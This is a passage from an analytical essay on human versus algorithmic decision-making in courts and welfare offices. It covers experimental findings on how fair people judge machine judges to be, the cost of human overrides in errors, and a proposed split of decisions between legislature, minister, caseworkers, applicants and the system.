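Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that human flaws do not by themselves make machines an improvement, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. That may be a good reason to have a person decide whether to take a child from its parents, but it is less relevant to applying an income limit. Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, so a legislature could still reserve particular decisions for people, as Germany does with many discretionary ones.

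### What people think of machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans consider machine judges less fair. In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read a story about a man who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm, described in both cases as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether the man had a hearing and whether others could follow the decision-maker's reasoning. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

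| Difference in the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| The man has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Others can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges was no clearer in a case about a prison sentence than in one about a camera. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That is a low standard for the human judge, and a human judge who offered both still scored higher than an algorithm that did.

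Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap in trust, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. Its poorer understanding of the man's point of view accounted for 12%, and his reduced chance to speak for 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the gap could disappear as people see evidence that algorithms are accurate.

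Newer experiments add a person who sees the algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 7,651 participants that this arrangement closed the fairness gap even when the person barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but not among everyone. A University of Hong Kong seminar summary with the same title reports that Black participants considered the mixed procedure less fair than White participants did. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people viewed mixed decisions much like human ones.

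The amount of human involvement may matter more outside the courts. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants gave the highest ratings to machine predictions combined with a lot of human involvement, and the lowest to full automation.

People don't always want a human decision-maker, though. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how to redistribute money. They still rated people's decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and ideas of fairness.

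These are reactions to short stories and online tasks, and someone whose own income is at stake may feel differently. They also show whether people consider a procedure fair, not whether they have good reason to accept it. If a brief look by a person is enough to satisfy the public, an office can win acceptance with a review that catches almost nothing. According to the HKU summary, nominal oversight could make unfair procedures look legitimate. Participants may have valued a person's power to stop an outrageous decision, but they may also have overestimated how much a quick review would catch.

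### What it takes to have the final say

A person can have the right to decide without being the better judge, but she needs to understand what she is authorising. A client who can't read floor plans doesn't know what the house she approves will be like. She could find out by walking through a full-size model, without learning how to calculate the load on a beam. Likewise, a minister who sets the office's policy needs to know that a change would refuse 300 more families a month, and which families they would be, but not how the software works. A reviewer needs to understand more than this to catch the system's mistakes, but 24 seconds per case is too little time to meet even the lower standard.

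The minister also needs to be able to refuse. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, rejecting the system stops everyone's payments, so she will probably keep it whatever she thinks of it. Her power to refuse therefore depends on paying people who can do the work in the meantime. The right to decide thus differs from meaningful human control, which a system may satisfy by responding to people's reasons even if nobody is able to refuse it.

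Finally, she has to accept some worse results. If people may overrule a machine only when they are more likely to be right, their authority depends on competence again. Huq describes how, in 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents got a process they preferred, but some probably kept dangerous pipes for longer.

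If the AI's accuracy is a, the person's accuracy is h, and a mistake does harm H, giving her a decision costs an average of

$$(a-h) \times H$$

If a caseworker is right 85% of the time, a system is right 90% of the time and each mistake does $350 of harm, leaving the decision to her costs an average of $17.50 per case, plus her time. If the system improves to 99%, that rises to $49, even though she is as good at her job as before. Someone who regards a human decision as a right may refuse to put a price on it, but the extra mistakes still harm applicants.

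### Which decisions the office should keep

Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a day and the system gets 90% right. If caseworkers decided every case, at 40 minutes each, the office would need 1,000 caseworkers and would make 1,500 mistakes a day, compared with the system's 1,000. Neither preference nor legitimacy justifies this for routine cases, since most applicants presumably want the right answer and the legislature has already settled the rules. The reasons for human authority are much stronger for some other decisions.

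| Decision | Who keeps it | Ground | Cost in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good excuse, and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than an overpayment | The legislature | Legitimacy | None that a test could count, because people disagree about the right answer |
| Whether to use, change or stop the system | A minister who answers to the legislature | Legitimacy | About 50 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions if caseworkers take over |
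| Which training course to take | The applicant | Preference | Some applicants regret their choice |
| A refusal that the applicant asks a person to reconsider | A caseworker | Legitimacy | About 5 more mistakes per 100 cases, if these cases are typical |
| Other decisions on who qualifies | The system, with random checks | None once the system is more accurate | Keeping them with people would add up to 500 mistakes a day |

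The ten caseworkers could reconsider 100 refusals a day at 40 minutes each. On typical cases, they would make 14 more mistakes per 100 than a system that is 99% accurate. But the refusals that applicants contest may not be typical, since applicants have more reason to object when the system is wrong. Applicants can also explain what the file leaves out. If the system is right about only 70% of the contested refusals and caseworkers get 85% right after a conversation, reconsidering them prevents 15 mistakes per 100.

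Reconsideration on request also means that only the people who choose it take the risk. The office could tell applicants how often caseworkers and the system are right in such cases, and let them decide. A law requiring a caseworker to sign every refusal would not give applicants that choice. If the system refuses 2,000 people a day, caseworkers would also have two minutes for each signature. Such a law might look fair to the participants in the 2026 experiments, but it would not give applicants a hearing.

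However, some people who need a hearing will be too ill or too intimidated to ask for one, so the office would have to offer help as well. The office could also get more requests than it can handle. If a quarter of the 2,000 applicants asked, it would need 50 caseworkers.

The legislature has to choose how to weigh different mistakes before anyone can say which system is better. Suppose one system makes 100 wrongful refusals and 900 overpayments in 10,000 decisions, while another makes 300 wrongful refusals and 500 overpayments. The second makes 200 fewer mistakes, but the first is better if a wrongful refusal counts for more than twice as much as an overpayment. An AI system might predict which weight most citizens would choose, but it couldn't settle how much say the minority should have or give its members a chance to change the majority's mind.
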